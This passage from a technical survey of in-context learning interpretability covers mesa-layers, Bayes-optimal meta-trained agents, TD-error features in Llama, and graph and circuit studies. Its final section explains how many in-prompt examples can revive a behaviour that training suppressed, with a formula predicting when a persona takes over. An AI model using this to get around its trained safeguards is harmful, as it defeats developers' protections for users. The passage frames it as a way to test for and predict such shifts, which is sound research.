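½ Σ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ‖Φ‖² / (2λ),

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values so far, and applies Φ to the query. This is ridge regression with a penalty of 1/λ. If the keys and values are the pairs in the sequence 1, 2, 4, a penalty of 5 gives Φ = 1 and a prediction of 4. With almost no penalty, the prediction is close to 8. Linear attention would need infinitely many layers to reach the exact solution.

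The mesa-layer is closely related to DeltaNet, an earlier design that takes one gradient step per token. The mesa-layer updates its exact solution as each token arrives, and its memory doesn't grow with context length. But it has to process tokens one after another, which is a disadvantage when training on current hardware. Networks that combined it with softmax attention generally did better than networks of mesa-layers alone.

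*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives weights that let a transformer with masked linear attention compute the exact least-squares solution, including the division that a single linear attention layer can't perform. The researchers know the transformer's procedure because they wrote it, but it solves only simple linear regression.

Dherin and colleagues tried to convert a context into an actual change to the model's weights. Their implied update differs for every question, so they fitted one fixed update to as many as 100 questions about the same context. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the fixed update came close to reproducing the effect of the context, even on questions not used in the fitting. Researchers could store, inspect or remove such an update. They have yet to test whether one update can replace the varied contexts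 of a language model.

In a mesa-layer, developers know the inner objective and can read the solution Φ for any context. They can also calculate how a single wrong example, such as the mistyped insect, would change it. But training still determines the keys, values and queries, and therefore what the regression predicts. If a language model contained such layers, researchers would know how each one learns but would still have to find out what it is learning to predict.

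## Learning from reward in meta-trained agents and in Llama 3 70B

Reward is less informative than the regression prompts, which include the right answer for every example. An agent that earns 3 points for an action learns nothing directly about the actions it didn't take, and the points may arrive several steps after the action that earned them. To learn from reward with fixed weights, a network has to keep track of its past actions and their results in its activations.

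### Coins and slot machines

Learned adaptation is easiest to study in games where researchers can calculate the best possible play. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained small recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. In a typical prediction task, the network sees 20 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts each one. In a typical bandit task, it pulls one of two levers on each of 20 turns, and each lever has its own unknown chance of paying out. Every episode has new biases from a fixed distribution, so the weights can store the distribution but not the current coin's bias.

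If all biases are equally likely, the best predictor only has to count. After h heads and t tails, it predicts heads with probability

(h + 1) / (h + t + 2),

which is 3/5 after heads, tails, heads. The order of the flips makes no difference.

For the levers, an agent needs the number of successes and failures on each, but the counts alone don't settle which lever to pull. Suppose the left lever has paid out on two of three pulls and nobody has tried the right one. The expected payouts are 60% and 50%, so left looks better. But the right lever might turn out to pay nearly every time, and the agent could then use it for the rest of the episode. The best choice is the lever with the highest value of

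Q(lever, counts) = Σ p(reward | counts) · [reward + γ · max Q(next lever, new counts)],

where the sum runs over possible rewards and γ is a discount factor, here 0.95, that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that plays this way is Bayes-optimal, which means that no other agent does better on average over the distribution of tasks.

After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were virtually indistinguishable from the optimum. Different algorithms can produce the same outputs, as the regression transformers showed, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the two kinds of agent keep in memory.

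### Translating one agent's states into the other's

Both agents are state machines. At each step, they combine the new input with their current state to produce an output and a new state. The optimal agent's state is its counts. The network's state is a vector of 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandit tasks. The optimal agent simulates the network if some function φ translates every network state into a state of the optimal agent, so that the two stay in step on any sequence of inputs and always give the same output. Mikulik and colleagues tested an approximate version of this:

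1. They gave both agents the same inputs and compressed the network's state to as many dimensions as the optimal agent's state has, between two and four.
2. They trained another small network to serve as φ, using 500 episodes.
3. On 500 new episodes, they measured the state dissimilarity, the mean squared error between the translated states and the optimal agent's actual states.
4. They also measured the output dissimilarity, which is how far the output computed from the translated state differs from the original output. For bandits they compared rewards instead of actions, because several policies can be equally good.

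Both measures were close to zero when Mikulik and colleagues mapped network states to counts. When they mapped counts to network states, the states still matched fairly well, but the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. They suspect that the networks store more information than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave a network in two different states, because training doesn't push networks to discard the order. A function can map both states to the same counts, but it can't recover both states from those counts.

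As a control, they applied the same tests to networks with random, untrained weights. State dissimilarity was often no higher in these networks than in trained ones. Their explanation is that an untrained recurrent network tends to map each input history to a distinct memory state, from which φ could compute the counts itself, a familiar weakness of flexible probes. The outputs are a better guide, since an untrained network's predictions would not be expected to follow the counts.

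Translating network states into counts is a fairly weak test, even with the outputs included. A network that stored the whole sequence of flips and counted them only when it had to predict would pass, because φ could also do the counting and the predictions would be right. Translating in the other direction is more informative. The researchers build a network state from the counts, substitute it for the network's real memory and see what the network outputs, which is much like patching. The mismatches appeared in this test, but they may overstate the difference, because the researchers set every dimension that φ did not cover to its average value, which could have disturbed the output.

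### Why few tasks have a known optimum

These tests require one agent whose states people already understand. With two levers, two outcomes and 20 turns, there are 4²⁰ possible histories, or about 1.1 trillion. The problem is manageable only because the order of the results doesn't matter and the Gittins index gives each lever a separate score. These simplifications would usually fail if the levers' payouts drifted over time or if one choice affected which choices came next.

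The method can compare any two agents, so it doesn't strictly need an optimal one, but finding that two opaque networks resemble each other doesn't explain how either one works. Mikulik and colleagues add that a trained network will be optimal only if it can represent the optimal solution and training finds it, and one or both conditions may fail in complex tasks.

### A transformer that learns its way around mazes

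The shortest route to a reward in a maze is easy to work out from a map, but it is much less clear how an agent should find it after wandering around. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained three-layer transformers to do this, then tested whether the models used either of two standard kinds of reinforcement learning.

Each token in the model's context records one step of a mostly random exploration, giving the starting room, the action, the next room and the reward. A final query token gives the agent's current room, and the model has to choose an action. During training, it learned from the correct action for each query, so the outer loop was ordinary supervised learning. One set of tasks used 5 × 5 grids, and the other used tree-shaped mazes with up to 127 rooms and the reward at the end of a branch. Each maze had new random vectors for its rooms, so the model could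 not recognize a room from training.

In new grids, the model did nearly as well as possible after finding the reward once. It also took shortcuts through rooms it had never visited. In two tests where the context contained only a roundabout route, it took the shortest path more than 60% of the time, compared with 2% for random actions. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward from each action, did worse with the same experience, even after many passes over it. That comparison favours the transformer because it had been trained on thousands of grids, while Q-learning started each one with no prior information about its structure.

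### Two standard algorithms that did not fit

The first candidate was value-based learning, in which an agent learns how good each room is and moves towards better ones. If the reward is d moves away, the value of a room is

V = γᵈ.

Fang and Rajan trained linear probes to read V from the activations at the query. In the grids, the probes worked well, but they worked even better when d was the straight-line distance to the reward. For example, a room two steps across and two steps up from the reward is four moves away, so with γ = 0.8 its value is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The straight-line distance is 2.83, which gives about 0.53. The agent can't move diagonally, so an agent that learns values should arrive at 0.41. The better fit for straight-line distance suggests that the model represents positions, and that the probe can read a value only because value depends on position. In the tree mazes,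 the probes could read the value only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too short a range to guide an agent through the maze.

The second candidate was planning, in which the agent works through the rooms between itself and the reward before it moves. Fang and Rajan first measured how sensitive the choice of the best action was to each remembered step. Steps near the agent and near the reward affected the choice, but those in between had little or no influence. They then blocked the query from attending to any memory that involved a particular room. The model still chose correctly without access to rooms in the middle of the route.

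Earlier studies had concluded from the behaviour of meta-trained agents that the agents plan. Those studies examined different agents, so both conclusions could be right, but an agent can take an efficient route without having planned it.

### Answers stored in the memories

Fang and Rajan propose a different procedure for each kind of maze. In a grid, the model uses the remembered steps to work out where the rooms are relative to each other. It then computes the direction from the current room to the reward and moves that way. If the agent is at (1, 1) and the reward at (4, 2), the direction is about 18° above horizontal, so it should go right. Probes could read both the room's position and the direction to the reward by the second layer. Blocking attention to memories near the agent or the reward hurt performance when done in the second layer, but not in the first or third.

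In a full tree maze, the best action is to go back towards the root in all but 6 of the 127 rooms. These six lie on the path from the root to the reward, where the agent has to turn left or right. The proposed procedure takes advantage of this:

1. The memory tokens exchange information and mark the steps that lie on the path to the reward.
2. The query looks for marked memories of the room the agent is in.
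3. If it finds one, the model reads the correct turn from it. Otherwise, the agent goes back towards the root.

To test this, the researchers restricted what the query could attend to in the last layer. Memories of the current room were enough for the right choice if they lay on the path, even if the remembered step led away from the reward, but memories off the path were not. Probes could also read from the memory tokens whether a step was on the path. Their accuracy rose first for steps near the reward and those farthest from it, then for those in between.

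Fang and Rajan conclude that the model's strategy is neither value-based learning nor planning. For the tree mazes, this conclusion depends on the definition of planning. The memory tokens cannot attend to the query, so they must mark the path without information about the agent's location. One could describe this as planning in advance and storing the result. The experiments rule out only that the model works through the route when it chooses.

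The proposed procedures are also less certain than the negative results, because the evidence for them comes from probes and blocked attention. The researchers did not change the stored direction or the mark itself. If the account of the tree mazes is right, removing the mark from the relevant memories should make the agent turn back where it would otherwise go left or right. Most of the analysis covers one model for each kind of maze, the best from several training runs. Some of the results also held in a six-layer tree-maze model.

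### Temporal-difference error

Q-learning improves its estimates with a quantity called the temporal-difference error, or TD error. It is the reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state:

δ = r + γ V(next) − V(current).

Suppose an agent values its current state at 0.4. It takes an action, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state that it values at 0.5. With γ = 0.9,

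δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.05.

The outcome was better than expected, so the agent raises its estimate by a fraction of the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.40 + 0.1 × 1.05 = 0.505. Q-learning assigns values to actions and uses the value of the best action available in the next state as that state's value.

The error can be positive without any reward. If the reward had been 0, δ would have been 0.05, because the next state was slightly better than the current value implied. Such errors gradually spread credit for a reward back to earlier choices. Neuroscientists have found similar signals in the dopamine systems of several species.

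### Looking for the error in Llama

Learning to predict text does not obviously require a language model to compute a TD error. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024) looked for one in Llama 3 70B. For each task, they trained a separate SAE on the residual stream after each of the model's 80 layers, then searched for features whose activations rose and fell with the TD error of a Q-learning model.

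In the first task, Llama 3 70B picks left or right and sees an apple or an orange, but receives no points. It then picks left or right again and receives points. An agent that cares only about immediate reward has no basis for the first choice. Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes, and often found the best strategy. The 8-billion-parameter version stayed at about chance.

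Q-learning described Llama's choices better than a version with γ = 0, which considers only immediate reward. Its negative log-likelihood was 2,729, compared with 2,864 for the γ = 0 version (lower is better). The difference is statistically significant but not large. Averaged over 100 games, Q-learning assigned about four times as much probability to the full sequence of choices in a typical game, which contains dozens of choices.

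The best feature, after layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error, so a linear relation accounts for about a third of the variance. When Demircan and colleagues changed the points or the consequences of the first choice halfway through some games, both the TD error and the feature jumped.

They then ablated the TD feature before each of Llama's choices. Llama scored significantly lower, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Ablating the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not make the choices less like Q-learning. Multiplying the TD feature by −10 also weakened the correlations of later features with both action values and TD errors.

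In the second task, Llama predicted the next move of a Q-learning agent in a 5 × 5 grid from the agent's earlier moves. Its predictions were better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was not just learning to continue a sequence of moves. When Demircan and colleagues ablated four features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error, the predictions became significantly worse. Ablating control features made very little difference.

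There were no rewards in the third task. Llama saw a list of objects produced by a random walk between 15 connected points, and predicted the next object. TD learning can still apply if the agent learns how often it will visit each point in future, with later visits discounted. This is called the successor representation, and its error has one entry for each point:

δ = (1 for the current point, 0 for all others) + γ M(next) − M(current),

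where M(s) is the list of expected future visits starting from s. Features in Llama had a correlation of up to 0.60 with this error, compared with 0.18 for a measure of surprise based on counting the observed steps. After the researchers ablated the best feature, Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. The most it could expect was 25%, since each point has four neighbours. Correlations with the error soon recovered in later layers, so Llama may compute it again or keep other copies.

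### Finding the variable one looked for

Searching 80 layers for the feature that best matches a chosen variable will always produce a best match. SAE training also treats each token as independent of the ones before it, a questionable assumption for a signal that builds up over a game. Some of the correlation may come from a shared trend, since TD errors usually shrink as an agent learns, and a feature that simply fades during a game would match them to some extent. The rule changes halfway through the game help test for this, because a fading feature would not jump at that point. The comparison with a Q-learning agent trained on random rewards also helps, because in the grid, Llama's features matched the values of the agent trained on the real rewards better.

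The ablations show that the features affect Llama's score, but not that they carry a TD error. A feature for "that was unexpected" or "this is going well" would also correlate with the error, and removing it might lower the score. The control is also imperfect, because Demircan and colleagues chose control features for their low correlation with the TD error, not for being equally active, and removing a rarely active feature would change little. A stronger test would set a feature to a particular value and check whether Llama's preference for the last action changed by the amount the learning rule predicts.

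A reviewer suggested that Llama might simply look up the most rewarding episode so far and repeat the action taken in each state. Q-learning described Llama's choices better than this look-up rule in the first task, but the two made very similar predictions in the 5 × 5 grid, so the grid task could hardly distinguish them. Demircan and colleagues then used a 7 × 7 grid with a new starting point in every episode. The look-up rule stayed near chance, while Llama still learned to predict the agent's moves. Llama's features also matched Q-learning's values better than the look-up values, by a wider margin than in the smaller grid.

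This is good evidence against simple look-up, but it doesn't rule out the kind of strategy that Fang and Rajan found in their grids, where the model locates the reward and moves towards it. Llama would not have to work out a map, because its prompts state the agent's coordinates. Such a strategy would also work from new starting points, and features for distance would correlate with Q-values, because the value of a move depends on the distance to the goal. It would be less able to explain the features that track errors, or the results from the first task, which has no geometry. Llama may well use different procedures for different tasks, as the maze transformers did.

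Demircan and colleagues repeated most of the analyses on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B and got qualitatively similar results in almost every case, so the finding is not specific to Llama. However, all three models date from 2024, and newer ones may learn from reward differently. Each SAE was also specific to one task, so the results don't show that a model uses a single TD feature for all three tasks.

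### How attention could compute the error

The features show where something like a TD error is present in Llama, but not how the model computes it. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) gives one possible method, a single layer of linear attention constructed to carry out SARSA. SARSA is a relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the next action actually taken instead of the best one.

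Each past step is a token with three parts: a vector x that describes the current state and action, the same kind of vector for the next state and action multiplied by γ, and the reward r. The last token holds the number 1 and a vector w, which the agent uses to estimate values as w · x. With the right weights, the match between the last token and a past step is

1 · r + w · (γ x_next) − w · x,

which is exactly the TD error. The head multiplies this by the learning rate and by x, averages over the steps and adds the result to w. To reproduce our example with a single step, let w = 0.4, x = 1 and x_next = 1.25, so that the two values are 0.4 and 0.5. The match is then 1.05, and w goes from 0.40 to 0.505.

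Liang and Lai also trained transformers to imitate the SARSA update and found the same structure in the trained weights. Their proof that training reaches this structure assumes that it starts close enough to the solution and that the training tasks are sufficiently varied. The transformer also receives w as input, whereas Llama receives only text and would have to build its values from that. If Llama had a head of this kind, its attention to a past step should grow with the size of the positive error there, which researchers could test. Standard attention weights can't be negative, so Llama would need another way to handle results that were worse than expected.

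## Graphs learned in context, and circuits that are not unique

The transformers that Fang and Rajan trained on mazes inferred where rooms lie from a list of remembered steps. Ordinary language models appear to do something similar when a prompt lists the steps of a walk through a map whose places are everyday words. Researchers disagree about whether the models infer the map or only repeat steps from the prompt. Some of the disagreement is specific to this task, but some comes from the wider problem that a search for the circuit behind a behaviour can return several different ones.

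### A random walk over 16 words

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. Their prompt is a random walk of up to 1,400 words, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", in which each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. Nothing in the prompt mentions a grid. Any neighbour of the last word is a valid continuation, so accuracy is the total probability that the model gives to those neighbours. Random guessing among the 16 words would score about 19%. Llama 3.1 8B reaches about 90% after roughly 1,000 words.

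The researchers took the model's residual stream after layer 26 of 32 and averaged it, for each word, over that word's occurrences in the last 50 tokens. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the 16 averages along the two directions in which they vary most. With enough context, the plot looks like the grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. The same happened with rings and hexagonal grids, and in four other Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

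They measured the match with the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose that "apple", "bird" and "car" form a line and that each activation is a single number. With the values 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 4, because the sum counts each connection twice. If "bird" and "car" swap values, it rises to 10. In Llama, the energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this order of events as a sign that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions.

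The words keep their usual meanings alongside the new ones. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the two strongest directions still showed the days in their usual order, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model came to predict neighbours on the shuffled ring.

Park and colleagues also ran a small causal test. They shifted the last word's activation so that its position in the plot matched another word's. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time with the shift, compared with 17% without it. Matching three principal components instead of two raised the rate to 68%.

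### Inferring the graph or copying pairs

Park and colleagues suggest that the model infers the graph, perhaps through a process that reduces the energy. A simpler possibility is that its induction heads copy pairs from earlier in the walk, such as "apple bird", which always produces a valid step in a random walk.

They considered this and compared Llama with a baseline that succeeds once the relevant word has appeared. For n words and l steps, the baseline's accuracy is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ, or 98% for a 25-word grid after 100 steps. Llama's accuracy didn't fit this curve, rising slowly at first and then quickly, and it didn't fit a baseline that needs two appearances either. But this only rules out copying that works perfectly after one or two appearances, and real induction heads could become more reliable with each repetition.

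Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, tested copying more directly by ablating heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy after 1,400 words was roughly as follows:

| Ablated heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 60% |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 40% |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | below 60% |
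| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 30% |

Removing the previous-token heads destroyed the grid in the plot, but removing the induction heads did not. Arditi proposes that the grid is a byproduct of what previous-token heads do. They add information about each word's predecessor to its vector, and in a random walk the predecessor is always a neighbour, so a word's average vector becomes a mixture of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors. When Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, PCA showed a clear grid.

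Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so we can treat their dot products as 0, and we give each a length of 1 for simplicity. After mixing, two adjacent words in the middle of the grid have a dot product of ¼ + ¼ = ½, because each now contains a quarter of the other. Two words diagonal to each other there share two neighbours, which gives 2 · ¼ · ¼ = ⅛. Words in opposite corners share no neighbours, so their dot product is 0. The vectors thus reflect distances on the grid, although the calculation does not involve inferring a grid.

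As Arditi acknowledges, mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid appears so late, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a mathematical account in which the vectors for different occurrences of a word converge within each layer as the context grows.

In a personal blog post, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) tested whether the grid affects the model's predictions by removing a three-dimensional subspace that contained most of it. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Removing the grid's subspace also added to the damage from ablating copying heads, so it seems to contribute something beyond what those heads do.

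This still doesn't show that the model uses a map. Ransome removed the directions along which the 16 words differ most, which may simply have made it harder for the model to distinguish the current word from the others. Copying needs that information too, since a model that mistakes "apple" for "sand" could copy whatever followed "sand" earlier. The test by Park and colleagues has the same weakness.

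### A step that the prompt never showed

The two explanations make different predictions about steps that have not yet occurred. Suppose the walk so far implies that "house" and "milk" are neighbors on the grid, but it has never moved between them in either direction. Copying gives "milk" no special advantage after "house". A model that has inferred the grid should give it a substantial probability.

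The usual prompts can't test this. A 4 × 4 grid has 24 connections, each of which the walk can take in two directions, so each possible step occurs about 29 times in 1,400 words. By the time Llama is accurate, it has seen practically every step. Leaving out a step on purpose doesn't solve the problem, because after 1,000 words a model that reasons well would conclude that the connection doesn't exist and make the same prediction as a model that only copies. The prompt has to be short enough that the step could be missing by chance, but Llama performs poorly on prompts that short. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) at least marks on its results for this task the point at which copying a seen successor first becomes possible.

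Another approach is to ask the model for something other than the next step. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed the random walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two rows below it. These pairs never occur next to each other in the walk, so the model can't find the answer by copying from it. The researchers tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. All four represented the grid in their activations, but they struggled to apply the rule. The best results were around 40%, on the 4 × 4 grid. Even these may reflect little use of the grid representation, because the six examples and the query include 13 of the 16 words, and guessing among the other three would score 33%. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't what made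 the task hard.

The same models could continue the walk immediately but struggled when a few formatting tokens came first, although the grid in their activations was just as good. We would expect this if the models were copying, because an induction head matches the current token, and a formatting token has no earlier neighbour on the grid to retrieve. Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely inert. They also tested leading reasoning models that write out their steps, and these succeeded sometimes but not reliably. A model could have a map and be unable to use it for an unfamiliar question, so the result limits how useful such a map could be but doesn't rule one out.

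### A contest between a grid and a ring

In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sequences that mixed 100-token stretches of a walk on the 4 × 4 grid with stretches of a walk on a ring of 16 words. Llama needed more context to follow the grid. The researchers argue that it starts with a bias against more complicated graphs (the grid has 24 connections, the ring 16), and that induction heads would treat both alike. But in 1,400 words of each walk, each possible step occurs about 44 times on the ring and 29 times on the grid, so copying that improves with repetition would also need more context on the grid.

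When the two graphs used the same words and half of the text came from each, PCA showed both layouts at once, in perpendicular directions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would have produced a single blend. But they don't compare the plots with what neighbour mixing would give for the same prompts, and principal components are always perpendicular. In the prompts with only the ring, a normalized Dirichlet energy rose slightly with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828, although a better match should lower it.

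Their interventions go further. They made 200 pairs of prompts, one from each graph, that ended in the same word. They then patched the residual stream at the last word from one prompt into the other, and measured

Δ = average logit of the word's neighbours in the donor's graph − average logit of its neighbours in the recipient's graph.

The effect was 0.60 after layer 16, 0.86 after layer 26 and 0.99 after layer 30, where 0 means no change and 1 means that the recipient fully adopts the donor's preference. The last figure is unsurprising, because two layers from the end the model has nearly finished its prediction, whatever method it used.

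The patch also favoured neighbours that had never appeared beside the last word in the recipient prompt. For these, the contrast was −2.8 after layer 16, but 0.5 after layer 26 and 2.0 after layer 30. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does more than replay steps it has seen. But the donor prompt almost certainly contained those steps many times, so the patch could have carried over predictions that the model had copied from that prompt.

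They steered the model with the average difference between grid and ring activations over 1,000 contexts of each kind. At the highest strength, this moved the predictions in new ring prompts 45% of the way towards the grid, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length and −1% for a vector from shuffled labels. The vector had much less effect on the specific neighbours that the ring prompt hadn't shown. The steering result is the hardest of their results to explain by copying alone, but the vector could reflect anything that differs on average between the two kinds of prompt, such as which words occur most often.

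They conclude that copying and inference of the graph run in parallel. They may well be right, but a model that only copies could pass most of their tests for inference, and they leave ablations of individual heads to future work. So far, the evidence for copying is considerably stronger than the evidence for inference.

### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

Arditi found heads that matter for the grid task, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues found a direction that matters for it in the same model. A similar situation arises in automated searches for circuits, which estimate how much each connection between attention heads and MLPs contributes to a behaviour, then keep a small set of connections that preserves it.

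Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Circuit A had 1,158 connections and circuit B had 1,289. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections found in either circuit. Repeating the procedure produced 20 good circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking.

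Circuit A also looks necessary. Without its connections, the model chose the right name 46% of the time, no better than guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of circuit B's connections remained. Two nearly separate circuits can evidently both pass the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity.

Earlier research had found backup heads, which take over only after researchers ablate the main ones. Chen and colleagues believe that their circuits instead work side by side in normal operation. But selecting about 1,200 of some 32,500 connections by gradient descent is itself a kind of training, so the search may assemble a circuit that can do the task but that the intact model hardly uses.

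### Circuits that depend on the inputs

The examples that researchers choose also affect which circuit they find. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two unrelated tasks: addition and entity binding, in which the model reads a list of boxes and their contents and must say what is in box D. They scored circuits by faithfulness, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model and 0 that it does no better than a model with the whole circuit ablated. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on binding. A single circuit found from an equal mixture of the tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding, but 98% of its connections also belonged to at least one of the circuits found for each task separately, so high faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism.

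They then compared versions of the same task that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, using four tasks and three models. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, the faithfulness of a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. The repeated-sequence copying task, which researchers use to study induction heads, was the only task in which circuits worked in both directions for every pair of versions, nine in all.

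### Components that every task uses

A circuit might also recur across examples because every task needs it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the importance of each component with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and kept the top 10%. They did the same with individual neurons inside the MLPs. A task's circuit consisted of the components or neurons kept in at least half of its examples. They then compared how much accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit with how much it lost on average when they ablated another task's circuit.

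| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of whole components were consistent across examples, but with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Circuits of neurons were specific to their task but varied across examples. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE features behaved much like circuits of neurons. The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. The two methods' component circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

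By this standard, Arditi's comparison with random heads shows that previous-token heads matter for the grid task, but not that they do anything specific to it. Şahin and colleagues found that ablating two such heads brought accuracy close to zero on a range of tasks, which suggests that they don't. Li and Subramani point out that this need not be a flaw, since a model may well reuse general-purpose operations for many tasks. The shared part would then deserve study in its own right.

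### Different circuits for the same computation

Two circuits can look different and still belong to one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied literal copying of repeated sequences, varying only how common the tokens were. They extracted 75 circuits by running three searches for each combination of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and five token sets (four frequency bands and a mixed control).

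Circuits for copying rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different connections, but other evidence suggests that the models copy both in the same way. Connections that seemed specific to one frequency band also helped with the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The models' activations for rare and common tokens were also interchangeable. Repeated searches on the same band returned different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search. To check that their tests could detect distinct mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to copy after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests did detect the difference between those two procedures.

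They also found that many evaluations overstate the accuracy of circuits. Measured accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher when researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, not just the ones the search selected.

This reply is convincing when circuits share a core. It doesn't obviously apply to circuits A and B in GPT-2, because they share so little, although they could still pass the same information along different routes. Exchanging activations between them would be one way to test whether they do.

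### What a claim about "the" mechanism requires

Researchers can reasonably treat literal copying as one mechanism that many different circuits describe, since these circuits also work on new inputs. The case is weaker for function vectors, because Opiełka and colleagues found nearly orthogonal vectors for the same concept in two question formats. A circuit found in one format may well fail on the other. On the graph task, Llama still scored about 40%, twice chance, without its 32 strongest induction heads. The remaining accuracy could come from weaker induction heads or from an inferred map, and these ablations don't distinguish between the two.

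Someone who has found a circuit for learned adaptation can therefore claim that it is sufficient for the behaviour on the inputs they tested. Calling it the mechanism implies that there are no good alternatives, and supporting that claim requires a deliberate search for them, such as the one with a penalty on overlap. Whether alternatives exist matters a great deal to a developer who wants to remove a behaviour, because ablating one circuit may leave another that can produce it. It matters less for predicting what a model will do. If Llama copies on the graph task, its predictions after "apple" should roughly follow how often each word has come after "apple" so far, regardless of which heads do the copying.

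## Predicting when many examples change a model's behaviour

Developers train models to avoid certain behaviours, but enough examples of such a behaviour in a long prompt can bring it back. Often the model's answers barely change over the first examples, then shift within a few more. Tests with only short prompts may miss this, so it would help to calculate in advance how many examples will cause the shift. As on the graph task, this calculation need not identify the attention heads involved.

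### Two influences on the same odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that the examples in a prompt and a steering vector both change the odds the model gives to a latent concept. A latent concept is something the text doesn't state but that would explain it, such as the personality of the speaker. If the model gives a persona probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p). The logarithm of the odds is 0 when p is 50%, and negative when p is lower. Their formula is

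log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

- N is the number of examples in the prompt, and m is the strength of the steering vector.
- b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. For conduct that training has suppressed, it is well below zero.
- a is the change in log-odds from one unit of steering.
- γ sets how much the examples count, and α sets how quickly later examples lose weight.

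The probability that the model answers in character is then 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

The sum comes from Bayes' rule, which adds a term for the evidence, here the examples, to the prior log-odds. For steering, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model represents the persona along one direction and that a linear classifier on that direction gives the log-odds. Adding the steering vector then raises the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so they describe steering as a change in the model's prior belief.

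Calling steering a kind of evidence would not change the formula, but we can test whether the two influences add on the log-odds scale.

### A persona that takes over at the 14th example

Suppose the persona's prior log-odds are −6.9, a probability of about 0.1%, and each example adds 0.5. The total is −0.4 after 13 examples and 0.1 after 14, so the persona becomes more likely than not at the 14th example. Steering that adds 3 raises the starting point to −3.9, so this happens at the 8th example instead.

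| Examples | Probability without steering | Probability with steering worth +3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
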